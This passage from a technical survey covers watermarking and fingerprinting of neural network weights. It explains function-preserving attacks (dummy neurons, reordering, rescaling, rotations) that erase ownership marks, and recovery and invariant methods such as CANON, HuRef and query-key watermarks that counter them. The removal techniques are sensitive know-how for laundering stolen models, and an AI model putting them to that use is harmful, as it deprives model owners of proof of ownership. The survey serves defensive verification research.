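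The owner can solve this by recording each canonical neuron's original position and length. In this example, the record would list positions 2, 1 and 3 and lengths 2, 3.16 and 1. Applying it to the suspect's canonical form restores the averages 2, −1 and 0.5, and the message 100. For a layer of 512 neurons, the record holds only 512 positions and 512 lengths, which is far less data than a reference model. It works only if the suspect's neurons still sort into the same order.

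Alternatively, the owner can embed the message in the canonical form during training, so that the verifier needs no record of the original order. The sorting rule then applies at every training step, and whenever two neurons swap places in the sorted order, their weights count towards different parts of the message. The owner could limit these swaps by training the sort values to stay well apart, which would also make the order harder to disturb later.

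## Finding and removing dummy neurons

Realignment works best when the suspect model has as many neurons as the owner's. If an attacker has added dummy neurons, which individually or as a group leave the output unchanged, the verifier should remove them first. Max-First, the repair rule that drops the neurons with the smallest weights, often deletes original neurons instead. More reliable methods look for duplicates, because the members of a clique or split must respond in proportion to one another for their contributions to add up correctly.

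### Searching for unusual weights

In their 2023 study of dummy neurons, Yan and colleagues considered three defenders: one who only knows that the suspect model contains dummies, one who also knows how the attack works, and one who has the original model as well.

A defender who doesn't know how the attack works can search for neurons with unusual weights. Yan and colleagues combined each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one list and tried two standard methods. K-means sorts a layer's neurons into clusters, and the defender treats the neurons in the abnormal cluster as dummies. Singular value decomposition finds the main directions in which the lists vary, and the defender flags outliers.

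Both methods detected zero neurons most easily and had the most trouble with splits. A split copy has the incoming weights of a real neuron, so it doesn't look unusual on its own. Deleting neurons on this evidence is also risky, because removing an original neuron changes the model's output.

### Merging neurons with proportional weights

A defender who knows the attack can search for the duplicates directly. Yan and colleagues give an algorithm that needs neither data nor the original model:

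1. In the first hidden layer, divide each neuron's incoming weights by their length. Neurons with proportional weights now have identical lists.
2. Merge all neurons with the same list into one. Multiply each neuron's outgoing weights by the length of its old incoming weights, and add up the results to get the merged neuron's outgoing weights.
3. Delete any neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero.
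4. Repeat with the next layer.

Suppose an attacker splits neuron A of the three-neuron network into A₁ and A₂, triples A₂'s incoming weights, and shuffles the layer.

| Suspect's neuron | Incoming weights | Length | Outgoing weight | Length × outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₂ | (9, 3) | 9.49 | 0.2 | 1.90 |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | (−2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A₁ | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 0.4 | 1.26 |

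Dividing the weights of A₁ and A₂ by their lengths gives (0.95, 0.32) for both. The merged neuron has an outgoing weight of 1.90 + 1.26 = 3.16, and the network still outputs 3 for the input (1, 1). For a clique, the sum in step 2 is zero, so step 3 deletes the merged neuron.

The algorithm has to start at the first layer because the attacker inserts dummies from back to front, using changes in earlier layers to hide duplicates in later ones. In the earlier example, the attacker disguised two clique members by splitting a neuron that feeds both. Merging that neuron's copies sums their outgoing weights, which makes the two members' incoming weights identical again, so the algorithm can recognize them as duplicates.

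Merging also undoes the disguised form of kernel padding, in which the rings around two copies' grids contain opposite numbers. Adding the grids turns the rings into zeros, which the verifier can cut off.

The published algorithm compares only weights, because Yan and colleagues assume layers without biases. In a layer with biases, the verifier must also include the bias in each list, since two neurons with the same weights but different biases respond differently. The comparison also needs a small tolerance, because rounding can make two lists that should be proportional slightly inexact.

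### Why the message is still unreadable

Yan and colleagues report that no dummy neurons remained after merging, but no scheme's message was recognizable. They give adjusted bit error rates (BERs), with a limit of 50%. The last column converts these back to the actual share of wrong bits.

| Scheme | Adjusted BER | Threshold | Actual BER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 52.99% | 43.86% | 46.5% |
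| RIGA | 54.83% | 42.74% | 46.9% |
| IPR-GAN | 62.37% | 41.96% | 52.3% |
| Greedy Residuals | 51.79% | 43.77% | 45.3% |
| Lottery Verification | 54.45% | 34.50% | 37.6% |
| DeepSigns | 52.74% | 42.68% | 45.0% |
| IPR-IC | 53.76% | 46.22% | 49.7% |
| DeepIPR | 57.42% | 46.26% | 53.1% |
| Passport-aware normalization | 54.59% | 45.79% | 50.0% |

Merging can't recover the original scale of the weights. In the example, every neuron now has incoming weights of length 1, while the lengths in the owner's model were 3.16, 2 and 1. Even with the neurons in the right order, the averages would be 0.63, −0.5 and 0.5, and the extractor would read 110 instead of 100.

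But lost scale can't fully explain this, because IPR-GAN reads only signs and Lottery Verification reads only which weights are zero, and positive rescaling changes neither. The attack also shuffles the neurons, and the algorithm leaves them in the suspect model's order. In the example, that order is A, C, B, and the extractor reads 111.

A defender with the original model can recover both the order and the scale of the neurons by comparing weights. Yan and colleagues argue this briefly and report no measurements, but the matching methods in the previous section show how to do it. In the example, cosine similarity identifies the three merged neurons, and the owner's model supplies their lengths. Restoring the order and lengths gives the averages 2, −1 and 0.5, and the message 100.

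The verifier should still merge the duplicates before matching. Keeping A₁ and discarding A₂ would leave an outgoing weight of 0.4 where the owner's model has 1. This would change the output and could damage a watermark in the next layer.

### Dummy neurons that aren't duplicates

*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) restates Sussmann's result that a tanh network with one hidden layer can be replaced by a smaller one computing the same function only if some neuron can be deleted or merged with another. A verifier who keeps deleting and merging neurons until neither is possible therefore removes every dummy from such a network.

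ReLU networks allow other kinds of redundancy. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give an example in which three neurons replace one:

ReLU(2*x*) = ReLU(2*x* − 1) − ReLU(−2*x* + 1) + ReLU(−2*x*) + 1.

The right side is 1 − 0 + 0 + 1 = 2 for *x* = 1 and 0 − 3 + 2 + 1 = 0 for *x* = −1, which matches the left side in both cases. The constant 1 goes into the next layer's bias. No two of the new neurons have proportional responses, so merging would leave all three in place.

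Another kind of redundancy can occur after the first hidden layer, where every input is the output of a ReLU and therefore never negative. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, point out that a neuron with no negative weights and no negative bias is always active there, so it behaves like a linear neuron. Suppose three such neurons have the weights (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, 4), no biases, and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −1. For the input (1, 2), their contributions sum to 4 + 7 − 11 = 0. They also cancel for every other non-negative input, although no two of the weight vectors are proportional.

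*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a broader clean-up that could remove this group. It deletes neurons whose output is constant over a chosen range of inputs and merges neurons that are always active over that range. But if one of the three neurons were an original, the verifier couldn't tell which one without the owner's model, because each is a combination of the other two. The clean-up would also leave Zhang and Bölcskei's three neurons in place whenever they switch on and off within the chosen range.

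None of these three papers tests such dummies against a watermark. Neurons with no negative weights might also look suspicious. Still, the fact that cliques and splits were successfully removed doesn't show that a verifier could remove every dummy.

### Why split copies can mislead NeuronMap

Li and colleagues expected NeuronMap, which pairs neurons by their responses to probe inputs, to cope with added neurons. They argued that extra neurons can't function like the original ones, since otherwise training the network would have been unnecessary. This is plausible for neurons with random weights but wrong for split copies, which an attacker makes by copying a trained neuron, without any further training. On the probes (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −2), A responds with 4, 0 and 1, and the tripled copy A₂ responds with 12, 0 and 3, exactly three times as much.

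NeuronMap goes through the suspect's neurons in order, pairs each with one of the owner's, and stops when all of the owner's neurons are taken. Suppose the owner's layer has neurons A, B and C, and the suspect's has A₁, A₂, B and C, in that order. NeuronMap pairs A₁ with the owner's A. Since A is now taken, it pairs A₂ with the owner's C, whose responses are the closest of those left. It then pairs B with B and discards the suspect's C, which was the correct match for the owner's C.

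The message happens to survive in this small example. In a large layer with 20% more neurons in random order, about a sixth of the neurons fall into the discarded part. One wrong pair can also cause others, because a neuron whose partner is already taken is matched with another neuron's partner. Li and colleagues didn't test this, and their threat model assumes the attacker leaves the architecture unchanged.

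A verifier could avoid the problem by searching in the other direction, looking for the best match to each of the owner's neurons among all the suspect's neurons. Either copy of A would then work if the scheme reads activations, because NeuronMap divides out the difference in scale. For a scheme that reads weights, the verifier would still have to merge the copies in the preceding layer so that their outgoing weights add up.

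### How CANON rewrites a network with branches

*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* proposes CANON, a recovery method that extends merging to networks with branches. It describes both the insertion and the removal of neurons with one rule. Let *y*_before be a layer's activations before an edit and *y*_after its activations afterwards. If *y*_before = *My*_after for some matrix *M*, the next layer can compute the same result as before:

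*Wy*_before = *W*(*My*_after) = (*WM*)*y*_after.

The next layer's weights *W* therefore become *WM*. During recovery, "before" refers to the attacked layer and "after" to the smaller, repaired one. In the split example with the order A₁, A₂, B, C, the attacked activations for the input (1, 1) are (4, 12, 0, 1), and the repaired ones should be (4, 0, 1). *M* has the rows (1, 0, 0), (3, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying the attacked outgoing weights (0.4, 0.2, 2, −1) by *M* gives the original weights, (0.4 + 3 × 0.2, 2, −1) = (1, 2, −1).

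Branches require the same correction in several places:

- If several layers read the same activations, CANON multiplies the weights of each one by *M*.
- If the network adds two branches, as in a residual block, both need the same neurons in the same order, so CANON gives them a shared layout.
- If the network joins two branches end to end, as Inception and DenseNet do, each branch keeps its own matrix. CANON places these matrices along the diagonal of a larger one, with zeros elsewhere.

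Yan and colleagues explain in an appendix how to insert dummies into ResNet and Inception, and they attacked models of both types. The CANON paper therefore understates the original attack by describing it as largely limited to simple, sequential networks. CANON adds a systematic way to track each edit through the network.

### Grouping neurons by their responses

CANON finds duplicates mainly from probe inputs:

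1. Feed the probes to the suspect model and record one number per neuron and probe, such as the neuron's average activation over the image. If batch normalization follows the layer, record the values after it.
2. Note for each probe whether the neuron is active, and group neurons with the same pattern.
3. Within each group, compare the recorded numbers of each pair of neurons. Take the median ratio over the probes, and treat the two neurons as duplicates if this ratio fits their responses closely enough.
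4. Multiply each duplicate's outgoing weights by its ratio and add them up. If the total is close to zero in every layer that reads these neurons, drop them all. Otherwise, keep one neuron and give it the total.

Of the three probes used above, A₁, A₂ and C are active on only the first and third, so they form one group. A₂ responds three times as strongly as A₁ on both. C responds a quarter as strongly as A₁ on one and equally strongly on the other, so it isn't a duplicate. The combined outgoing weight of A₁ and A₂ is 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1, so CANON keeps one of them.

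Step 4 has to check every layer because the weights of a group might cancel in one branch but not in another. Dropping such a group would change the output.

Two neurons can respond proportionally to a set of probes without being duplicates, like the pair that De Sousa Trias and colleagues found in an image classifier. To guard against this, CANON also requires the incoming weights to be proportional within a tight tolerance. The probes thus act as a first filter before much the same test that the merging algorithm uses.

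### The certificate

After the repair, the verifier compares the watermarked layers with those of the reference model. For each repaired neuron *i* and reference neuron *j*, the paper calculates the relative difference

*R*ᵢⱼ = |*w*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ| / (|*v*ᵢ| + ε),

where *w* and *v* are the incoming weights in the repaired and reference models, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The verifier repeatedly picks the smallest remaining difference and pairs those two neurons. The certificate passes if the largest difference among the final pairs is below a tolerance.

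If the certificate passes, the verifier treats the repaired weights as equivalent to the reference, apart from order and positive scaling, and the paper counts the recovery as complete. If there is no reference model or the certificate fails, the verifier runs the extractor directly on the repaired weights and checks how much of the lost similarity has returned. This fallback still uses the clean model's score, which an owner could record in advance.

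### The tests and the reported 100% recovery

The main experiments used the nine watermarking schemes that Yan and colleagues had attacked, with ResNet-18, EfficientNet, Inception-v3 and DenseNet models trained on MNIST handwritten digits. The five attacks were zero neurons, cliques, splits, and two kinds of mixed sequences. One kind applied a sequence of insertions to each layer, and the other drew separate sequences for groups of layers linked by residual connections. Each insertion added 20% or 50% more neurons, and the attacker also reordered and rescaled neurons at one selected place in the network.

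The certificate passed for all 360 combinations of network, scheme, attack and ratio, without changing accuracy. It also passed for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, even when the attacker added as many neurons as the layer already had. Recovery typically took around ten seconds and in most cases well under a minute. Mixed sequences took longest because the insertions compound.

CANON removed no neurons from 36 unattacked watermarked models, and their accuracy stayed the same. The share of matching bits changed in a few of them, by at most 3.9 percentage points, or five bits of a 128-bit message, for Lottery Verification on EfficientNet. The paper attributes these changes to numerical noise in the extractors. It reports no test on unrelated models, so the results don't show how often such a model would pass the certificate.

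The attack was less disguised than the original in that it inserted dummies from the first layer to the last and gave all copies in a split equal shares of the outgoing weight. Yan and colleagues avoided inserting dummies in this order because it leaves duplicates with visibly identical incoming weights. CANON might well handle the original order too, since it compares responses and repairs the first layers first, but the paper doesn't report testing this.

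### What the 100% depends on

CANON doesn't need the original model to find and merge the dummies, but the 100% figure comes from the certificate, which compares the repaired weights with the original model. The paper's repeated claim that CANON doesn't need the original model therefore doesn't apply to that figure.

Once the certificate passes, the reported share of matching bits always equals the clean model's. For RIGA on ResNet-18, this was 97.66%, although direct extraction from the repaired weights gave up to 100%. The score after certification therefore adds no information beyond the weight match, which is strong evidence of copying. The owner can already read the message from the reference model.

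The recovery mostly fails without the certificate. In the 20% and 50% tests, direct extraction matched between 32.8% and 60.9% of the bits for eight of the nine schemes, below the threshold of about 63% that Aramoon, Chen and Qu's standard sets for a 128-bit message. For the ninth scheme, RIGA, it matched 89.8% to 100%.

The paper doesn't explain why RIGA recovers so well. After Yan and colleagues merged the dummies in their own RIGA model, about 47% of the bits were still wrong. The two groups used different networks and may have implemented the extractor differently, so the good result might not hold for other versions of RIGA.

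For the other eight schemes, CANON's results agree with those of Yan and colleagues. A verifier can remove these dummy neurons without the original model, but needs the original to restore the remaining neurons' order and scale. CANON's tests include measurements for a defender who has the original model, which Yan and colleagues left out.

The paper's description of the certificate is incomplete, though. On ResNet-18, the largest difference between matched neurons was 0.0000 for every scheme and attack. But the printed formula has no scaling factor, so a neuron that the attacker had scaled by 1.4 would show a difference of 0.4. The formula also compares incoming weights position by position, so reordering one layer should cause differences in the next. The software presumably corrects for both, but the paper doesn't explain how.

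### The test without reordering and rescaling

The paper attributes the low scores from direct extraction to the attacker's deliberate reordering and rescaling. An appendix tests this by leaving out both edits on ResNet-18 with 20% added neurons. The table gives the percentage of bits that matched under direct extraction after CANON's repair.

| Scheme | Zero neurons, with reordering and rescaling | Splits, with reordering and rescaling | Zero neurons only | Splits only |
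|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 57.8 | 43.0 | 100 | 57.8 |
| RIGA | 97.7 | 99.2 | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| IPR-GAN | 51.6 | 50.0 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Greedy Residuals | 50.0 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 54.5 |
| Lottery Verification | 47.7 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 55.2 |
| DeepSigns | 48.4 | 50.0 | 100 | 59.5 |
| IPR-IC | 53.1 | 50.8 | 93.0 | 55.5 |
| DeepIPR | 53.1 | 35.9 | 100 | 57.8 |
| Passport-aware normalization | 51.6 | 53.9 | 100 | 58.7 |

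For zero neurons, the explanation fits six of the eight schemes that had failed. The other two, Greedy Residuals and Lottery Verification, stayed close to chance. The results for cliques were nearly the same. For splits, none of the eight schemes recovered properly.

The repair can change the order of the neurons. Suppose the original order is A, B, C, and an attacker splits C so that the layer reads A, C₁, B, C₂. If the verifier keeps C₁ and merges C₂ into it, the result is A, C, B. In a wide layer, moving one neuron shifts every neuron between its old and new positions by one place. The paper acknowledges that merging can relabel neurons, so a verifier needs the reference model even against an attacker who never deliberately reorders anything.

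The scores before recovery in the appendix are identical to those in the main experiment, to four decimals, for all 45 combinations of scheme and attack, and no explanation is given. A different attack should have changed at least some of the scores, so these figures may have been carried over from the main experiment. This doesn't affect the scores after recovery.

### Transformers and fine-tuned copies

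CANON doesn't carry its corrections through LayerNorm or attention, which it treats as barriers. All the tests used convolutional networks. In a transformer, a normalization step precedes every block, so CANON could not follow a change to the residual stream through the model. It might still be able to remove dummy neurons inside a feed-forward block, because the layers before and after those neurons lie between two barriers.

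Neither study tested a model fine-tuned after the dummies were added. Fine-tuning would gradually make the copies of a split neuron differ, because the training signal reaching a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights. Copies with outgoing weights of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, would receive different updates, and an exact comparison of weights would then find no duplicates. CANON allows small differences, but the paper doesn't report how much fine-tuning it can tolerate.

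## Signatures built from quantities the changes leave intact

Realignment and merging repair a suspect model before the check. An owner can avoid most of this work by reading an invariant, a quantity that the attacker's edits don't change. An invariant holds less information than the weights because it has the same value for every function-preserving variant it covers, which limits the length of the message it can carry.

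### Sums and products over neurons

The average incoming weights in the three-neuron network are 2, −1 and 0.5. Reordering the neurons leaves the sum of these averages (1.5) and their sorted list (−1, 0.5, 2) unchanged, but rescaling changes both.

Rescaling a neuron does not change the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. Neuron C has incoming weights (1, 0) and an outgoing weight of −1, so the product is (−1, 0). If an attacker multiplies the incoming weights by 4 and divides the outgoing weight by 4, the product is still (4, 0) × (−0.25) = (−1, 0). Neither rescaling nor reordering the neurons changes the sum of all three products, which is (3, 1) + (−4, 0) + (−1, 0) = (−2, 1).

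This sum is the matrix product *W*₂*W*₁. The attacker's matrix *M* cancels, since *W*₂*M*⁻¹*MW*₁ = *W*₂*W*₁. This holds for every invertible *M*, including the matrices that an attacker can insert between queries and keys in a transformer.

| Quantity | Numbers in the example | Survives | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 9 | neither edit | none |
| Sorted averages | 3 | reordering | which neuron has which average |
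| Sum of averages | 1 | reordering | the individual averages |
| Product for each neuron | 6 | rescaling | the split between incoming and outgoing weights |
| *W*₂*W*₁ | 2 | reordering and rescaling | the individual neurons |

With batch normalization, an attacker can flip signs and scale the incoming and outgoing weights by unrelated factors. Neither edit changes γ*wv*/σ, where *w* is an incoming weight and *v* an outgoing one. A sign flip negates both γ and *w*, and every scaling factor cancels.

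The loss of information can make a watermark useless. The extractor of Uchida and colleagues reads 576 averages, whose order depends on the preceding layer's neurons. The owner could remove this dependence by also averaging over the 64 input channels, but this would leave only nine numbers. The message should be shorter than that, so at most eight bits. An unrelated model matches all eight bits with probability 1/256, or about 0.004, which exceeds the limit of 0.003 that Aramoon, Chen and Qu set.

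### Added neurons and deeper networks

Adding dummy neurons also leaves the product *W*₂*W*₁ unchanged. A zero neuron adds nothing to it, and the contributions of the neurons in a clique cancel. For the split copies A₁ and A₂, with A₂'s incoming weights tripled, the contributions sum to 0.4 × (3, 1) + 0.2 × (9, 3) = (3, 1), the same as neuron A's contribution.

In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the output function *f* alone determines the product *W*₂*W*₁. Since ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) = *z*, a network without biases satisfies *f*(*x*) − *f*(−*x*) = *W*₂*W*₁*x*. In the example, *f*(1, 1) = 3 and *f*(−1, −1) = 4, so the difference is −1, which equals −2 × 1 + 1 × 1. The conclusion also holds for networks with biases, because their contribution to the difference stays bounded as *x* grows.

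An edit that preserves the output for every input therefore cannot change the product. For example, Zhang and Bölcskei replace one neuron with three that merging leaves in place. The original neuron's product is 2, and the replacements' products sum to 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) + 1 × (−2) = 2.

The argument fails if the inputs have a limited range. If the first input is never negative, for example, an attacker can change neuron B's outgoing weight from 2 to 5, which turns the product from (−2, 1) into (−8, 1) without affecting the output.

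In deeper networks, the product of two neighbouring layers still depends on the order and scale of the neurons before and after them. Only the product of all the layers, from input to output, cancels every matrix the attacker can insert. For a classifier with ten classes, that product has only ten rows. Transformers are easier to handle because the embedding matrix shares the order of the residual stream.

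### Frequency components of convolutional filters

In *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues use a quantity that changes predictably instead of staying fixed. They add a branch to an image network. The branch removes all but the lowest frequencies from its input and then applies a convolutional layer with 256 filters. The signature consists of certain frequency components of these filters.

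For a 3 × 3 grid of weights *W*ₜₛ and an input map of *M* × *N* pixels, the component at frequency (*u*, *v*) is

Σₜ Σₛ *W*ₜₛ e^(2π*i*(*ut*/*M* + *vs*/*N*)).

A filter has one grid per input channel, so each frequency gives one complex number per channel. The scheme uses frequencies where *u* is close to *M*/3 or 2*M*/3, or *v* is close to *N*/3 or 2*N*/3.

Fine-tuning barely changes these components. If the input is constant across the image, all the weights in a grid receive the same update *c*. The component at frequency one third along one direction then changes by *c*(1 + e^(2π*i*/3) + e^(4π*i*/3)) = 0. Removing the higher frequencies from the input keeps the branch close to this ideal case.

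Each component is a weighted sum of one filter's weights. Scaling a filter by a positive number therefore scales its components by the same number, and reordering the filters reorders the components. The verifier must first match the suspect's filters with the source model's. For each matched pair and each selected frequency, it calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists of components. The detection rate is the share of these similarities that reach 0.995.

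Tang and colleagues tested two orders of the branch's filters in AlexNet models on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, and the detection rate was 100% in every case. The rate was also 100% after they multiplied the branch's weights by 10 or 100, and for AlexNet and ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or Caltech-101.

The tests don't cover edits to the layer before the branch. Reordering that layer's neurons would rearrange the entries in each filter's list of components, and rescaling the neurons by different factors would distort those entries. The verifier would have to undo both edits first.

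An attacker could also overwrite the branch. In normally trained networks, adding strong noise to the branch's weights didn't change accuracy. Tang and colleagues therefore train the network to misclassify images when these weights change. The same noise then reduced AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.28% to 43.55%.

Although Tang and colleagues call the scheme a watermark, the owner doesn't choose what the components encode. The verifier only checks whether the components match the source model's.

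### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark carries a message that the owner chose, while a fingerprint shows only that two models share an origin. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) notes that "fingerprint" can also refer to embedded identifiers, but reserves the word for signatures that a model's weights already contain.

The distinction between a fingerprint and an embedded watermark matters when several developers start from the same public model. Alpaca and Vicuna, for example, are both fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a similarity of 99.38 out of 100 between them, almost the same as the 99.42 between Vicuna and LLaMA, so its fingerprint can't show whether one of the two fine-tuned models came from the other. If Alpaca's developers had embedded a watermark during fine-tuning, a verifier could look for it in Vicuna.

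A watermark can also identify the customer who leaked a copy. *SEAL* (2025) embeds up to 1,024 chosen bits in a language model. The owner reads them by feeding the model selected inputs and comparing its hidden states with secret vectors. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) places a watermark in directions that remain stable under compression, and reports that it survives fine-tuning, quantization and distillation. A watermark that survives these changes may still fail under reordering. If an attacker reorders the residual stream, the entries of each hidden state change order too, and the verifier has to restore the original order before comparing them with fixed vectors.

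Fingerprints can't carry such messages, but they require no preparation, so an owner can use one to trace copies of a model that is already public.

### HuRef's three products

HuRef multiplies a transformer's weight matrices in combinations that cancel an attacker's edits. Let *Ê* contain the embeddings of a fixed set of tokens, one per row. The three products are

- *ÊQK*ᵀ*Ê*ᵀ for queries and keys,
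- *ÊVOÊ*ᵀ for values and attention outputs,
- *ÊW*₁*W*₂*Ê*ᵀ for feed-forward blocks.

Suppose an attacker reorders the residual stream with *P* and inserts *A* between queries and keys. The first product becomes

(*ÊP*)(*P*ᵀ*QA*)(*A*⁻¹*K*ᵀ*P*)(*P*ᵀ*Ê*ᵀ) = *ÊQK*ᵀ*Ê*ᵀ.

The inserted matrices cancel in the second product for the same reason, and a reordering of the feed-forward neurons cancels in the third. The effect of rescaling these neurons also cancels, although Zeng and colleagues don't list rescaling among the changes.

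Each product has one row and one column per token, so its size doesn't depend on the width of the model. To choose the tokens, the verifier counts how often each one occurs in a large collection of text, discards those that never occur, and keeps the rarest of the rest. Discarding unused tokens helps exclude vocabulary that someone added later, and the verifier keeps rare tokens because further training changes them least. The fingerprint uses only the last two layers, which give six products.

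Zeng and colleagues compare these products by cosine similarity, multiplied by 100.

| Models compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Seven base models, each with two derived models | 99.56 on average |
| LLaMA-7B and 13 derived models, all pairs | 94.14 on average |
| LLaMA-7B and BiLLa, its least similar derived model | 82.56 |
| 28 independently trained models, all pairs | 0.38 on average |

They also compared 51 derived models with 18 base models, and the most similar base was the right one every time. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same perfect score for HuRef on 48 derived models from six families. Deciding whether a model derives from any of the bases is harder than picking the closest one, and HuRef missed some derived models on that task in Zeng and colleagues' later AWM tests.

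An attacker could try to remove the fingerprint by further training. The HuRef study tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with an extra loss that pushed the weights away from their original direction. The model's performance quickly fell towards random guessing.

The study also proposes a way to publish the fingerprint without revealing the weights. A neural network converts the products into a picture of a dog, and similar products give similar pictures. A zero-knowledge proof confirms, without disclosing the underlying data, that the developer calculated the picture correctly. In a test, human subjects identified the related models with 94.74% accuracy.

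Zeng and colleagues state that their list covers every change that preserves both architecture and output. The list omits the rotations and new normalization scales that Zhu and colleagues used to defeat HuRef. Once the verifier multiplies the scales into the next matrices, a rotation cancels just as *P* does.

### Products of feed-forward matrices

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) leaves out the embeddings and uses the product of each feed-forward block's matrices, *M* = *W*₁*W*₂. Reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change *M*. For LLaMA-2-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per block, *M* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

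Training gives these products similar diagonals even in unrelated models, so the method removes the shared part before comparing them:

1. Calculate the average of *M*'s diagonal entries and subtract it from each of them.
2. Divide the result by its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every block of one model and every block of the other.
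4. Pair the blocks with the Hungarian algorithm and average the similarities of the pairs.

In a test with small GPT-2 models, step 1 reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

Another test used 52 pairs of small residual networks, 30 of which were related. The table gives the AUC for this method, for direct cosine similarity between weights, and for *Git Re-Basin* with a scale correction.

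| Edit | Centered products | Direct comparison | *Git Re-Basin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Strong rescaling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| Both, then fine-tuning | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 |

*Git Re-Basin* was equally accurate but slower, taking 388 milliseconds per comparison on the GPT-2 models, compared with 5 for the centered products. Thakur and Khoury didn't rescale those models because, with GELU, rescaling would change their outputs.

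In a comparison of LLaMA-2-7B with public models of the same shape, its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored only 0.336, but none of the seven independent models scored above 0.0004. In the GPT-2 test, models trained only to imitate another model's outputs scored about 0.002, so the score reflects inherited weights rather than similar behavior.

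In these tests, the attacker reorders only the neurons inside each block. Reordering the residual stream also preserves the function, but it turns *M* into *P*ᵀ*MP*. This moves the entries to other rows and columns, so the similarity would probably fall close to zero. A verifier could prevent this by first restoring the stream's order from the embeddings, as AWM does.

Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the stream would defeat their signature. They argue that common models are safe because their learned normalization scales prevent such a rotation from preserving the model's function, but SliceGPT's method removes this obstacle.

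### Singular values and other summaries

A verifier can also use only a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs along its main directions. Rotating the residual stream by *R* turns *QK*ᵀ into *R*ᵀ*QK*ᵀ*R*, which has the same singular values. *SELF* (2025) builds a fingerprint from these values and the eigenvalues of a second matrix. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) groups SELF with GhostSpec, which also uses singular values of products in which the attacker's matrices cancel.

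Singular values can be compared without embeddings or realignment, but they discard most of the information. In an attention head with 128 entries per query and a stream of 4,096 entries, about a million independent numbers determine *QK*ᵀ, but the matrix has at most 128 nonzero singular values. A watermark stored in them would therefore have at most 128 numbers per head to use.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, reduce each weight matrix *W* to a single number. They sort the *n* eigenvalues of *W*ᵀ*W* from smallest to largest, take the upper half, and calculate

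α = 1 + *k* / Σ ln(λⱼ/λₙ₋ₖ),

where *k* = *n*/2 and the sum covers the *k* largest eigenvalues. For the eigenvalues 1, 2, 4 and 8, this gives 1 + 2/(ln 2 + ln 4), or about 1.96. Reordering or rotating the matrix leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. Multiplying *W* by *c* multiplies them all by *c*², which cancels in the ratios.

A model with 32 blocks of seven matrices each has a signature of 224 numbers. For the matrix that Zhang and colleagues show as an example, Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, a further-trained version of it, both have values of about 2.85. They designed the signature mainly for organizing large collections of models and tested it on up to 499. An attacker can change the signature by scaling each neuron by a different factor, or by inserting a matrix between queries and keys, because these edits change the eigenvalues of the individual matrices.

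*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares how the standard deviation of the attention weights varies from layer to layer. Reordering the weights doesn't change these standard deviations, but inserting a matrix can.

### A watermark based on the query-key product

Guo and colleagues use an invariant to embed a watermark, by changing the embeddings of 50 randomly chosen tokens.

1. The owner picks a few other tokens, typically between 5 and 20, and calculates a row *a* = *eQK*ᵀ for each, where *e* is the token's embedding.
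2. For each of the 50 marked tokens, the owner shuffles the entries of its embedding with a secret permutation.
3. The owner replaces the last few entries so that the product of the shuffled embedding with every row *a* is zero.
4. The owner divides the new entries by a constant, such as 1,000, and reverses the shuffle.

For example, if the only row is *a* = (1, 2, 4) and the shuffled embedding starts with 0.6 and 0.3, the last entry must be −0.3, because 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 + 4 × (−0.3) = 0. The model stores this last entry as −0.0003. The paper's formula for step 1, *eQ*(*eK*)ᵀ, gives a single number, but the later steps need a full row, which *eQK*ᵀ gives.

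To check a model, the verifier multiplies the marked entries by the constant again and calculates the products, first with the secret shuffle and then with many random ones. A token passes if the secret shuffle's result is among the smallest, for instance in the lowest 20%. The check succeeds if at least 30 of the 50 tokens pass. A wrong key would succeed with a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so with 100,000 customers, the chance of accusing a wrong one is about 0.007%.

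The check succeeded every time on unmodified versions of Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B. After fine-tuning on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, 64% to 100% of the tokens still passed at the 20% limit. Even 64% is 32 tokens, just above the required 30.

A matrix inserted between queries and keys cancels in *a*. Without the secret shuffle, reordering or rotating the stream would cancel too, because multiplying *eQK*ᵀ by another token's embedding gives an entry of HuRef's first product. The shuffle comes between these two factors and prevents the cancellation. Guo and colleagues need the shuffle as the customer's key, so their extractor must first use the original model to restore the stream's order, and a rotation still defeats the extractor.

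### Which changes each signature survives

No study tested all of these changes, so the table is derived from the formulas. It assumes that the owner and the verifier both multiply the normalization scales into the next matrices before calculating anything.

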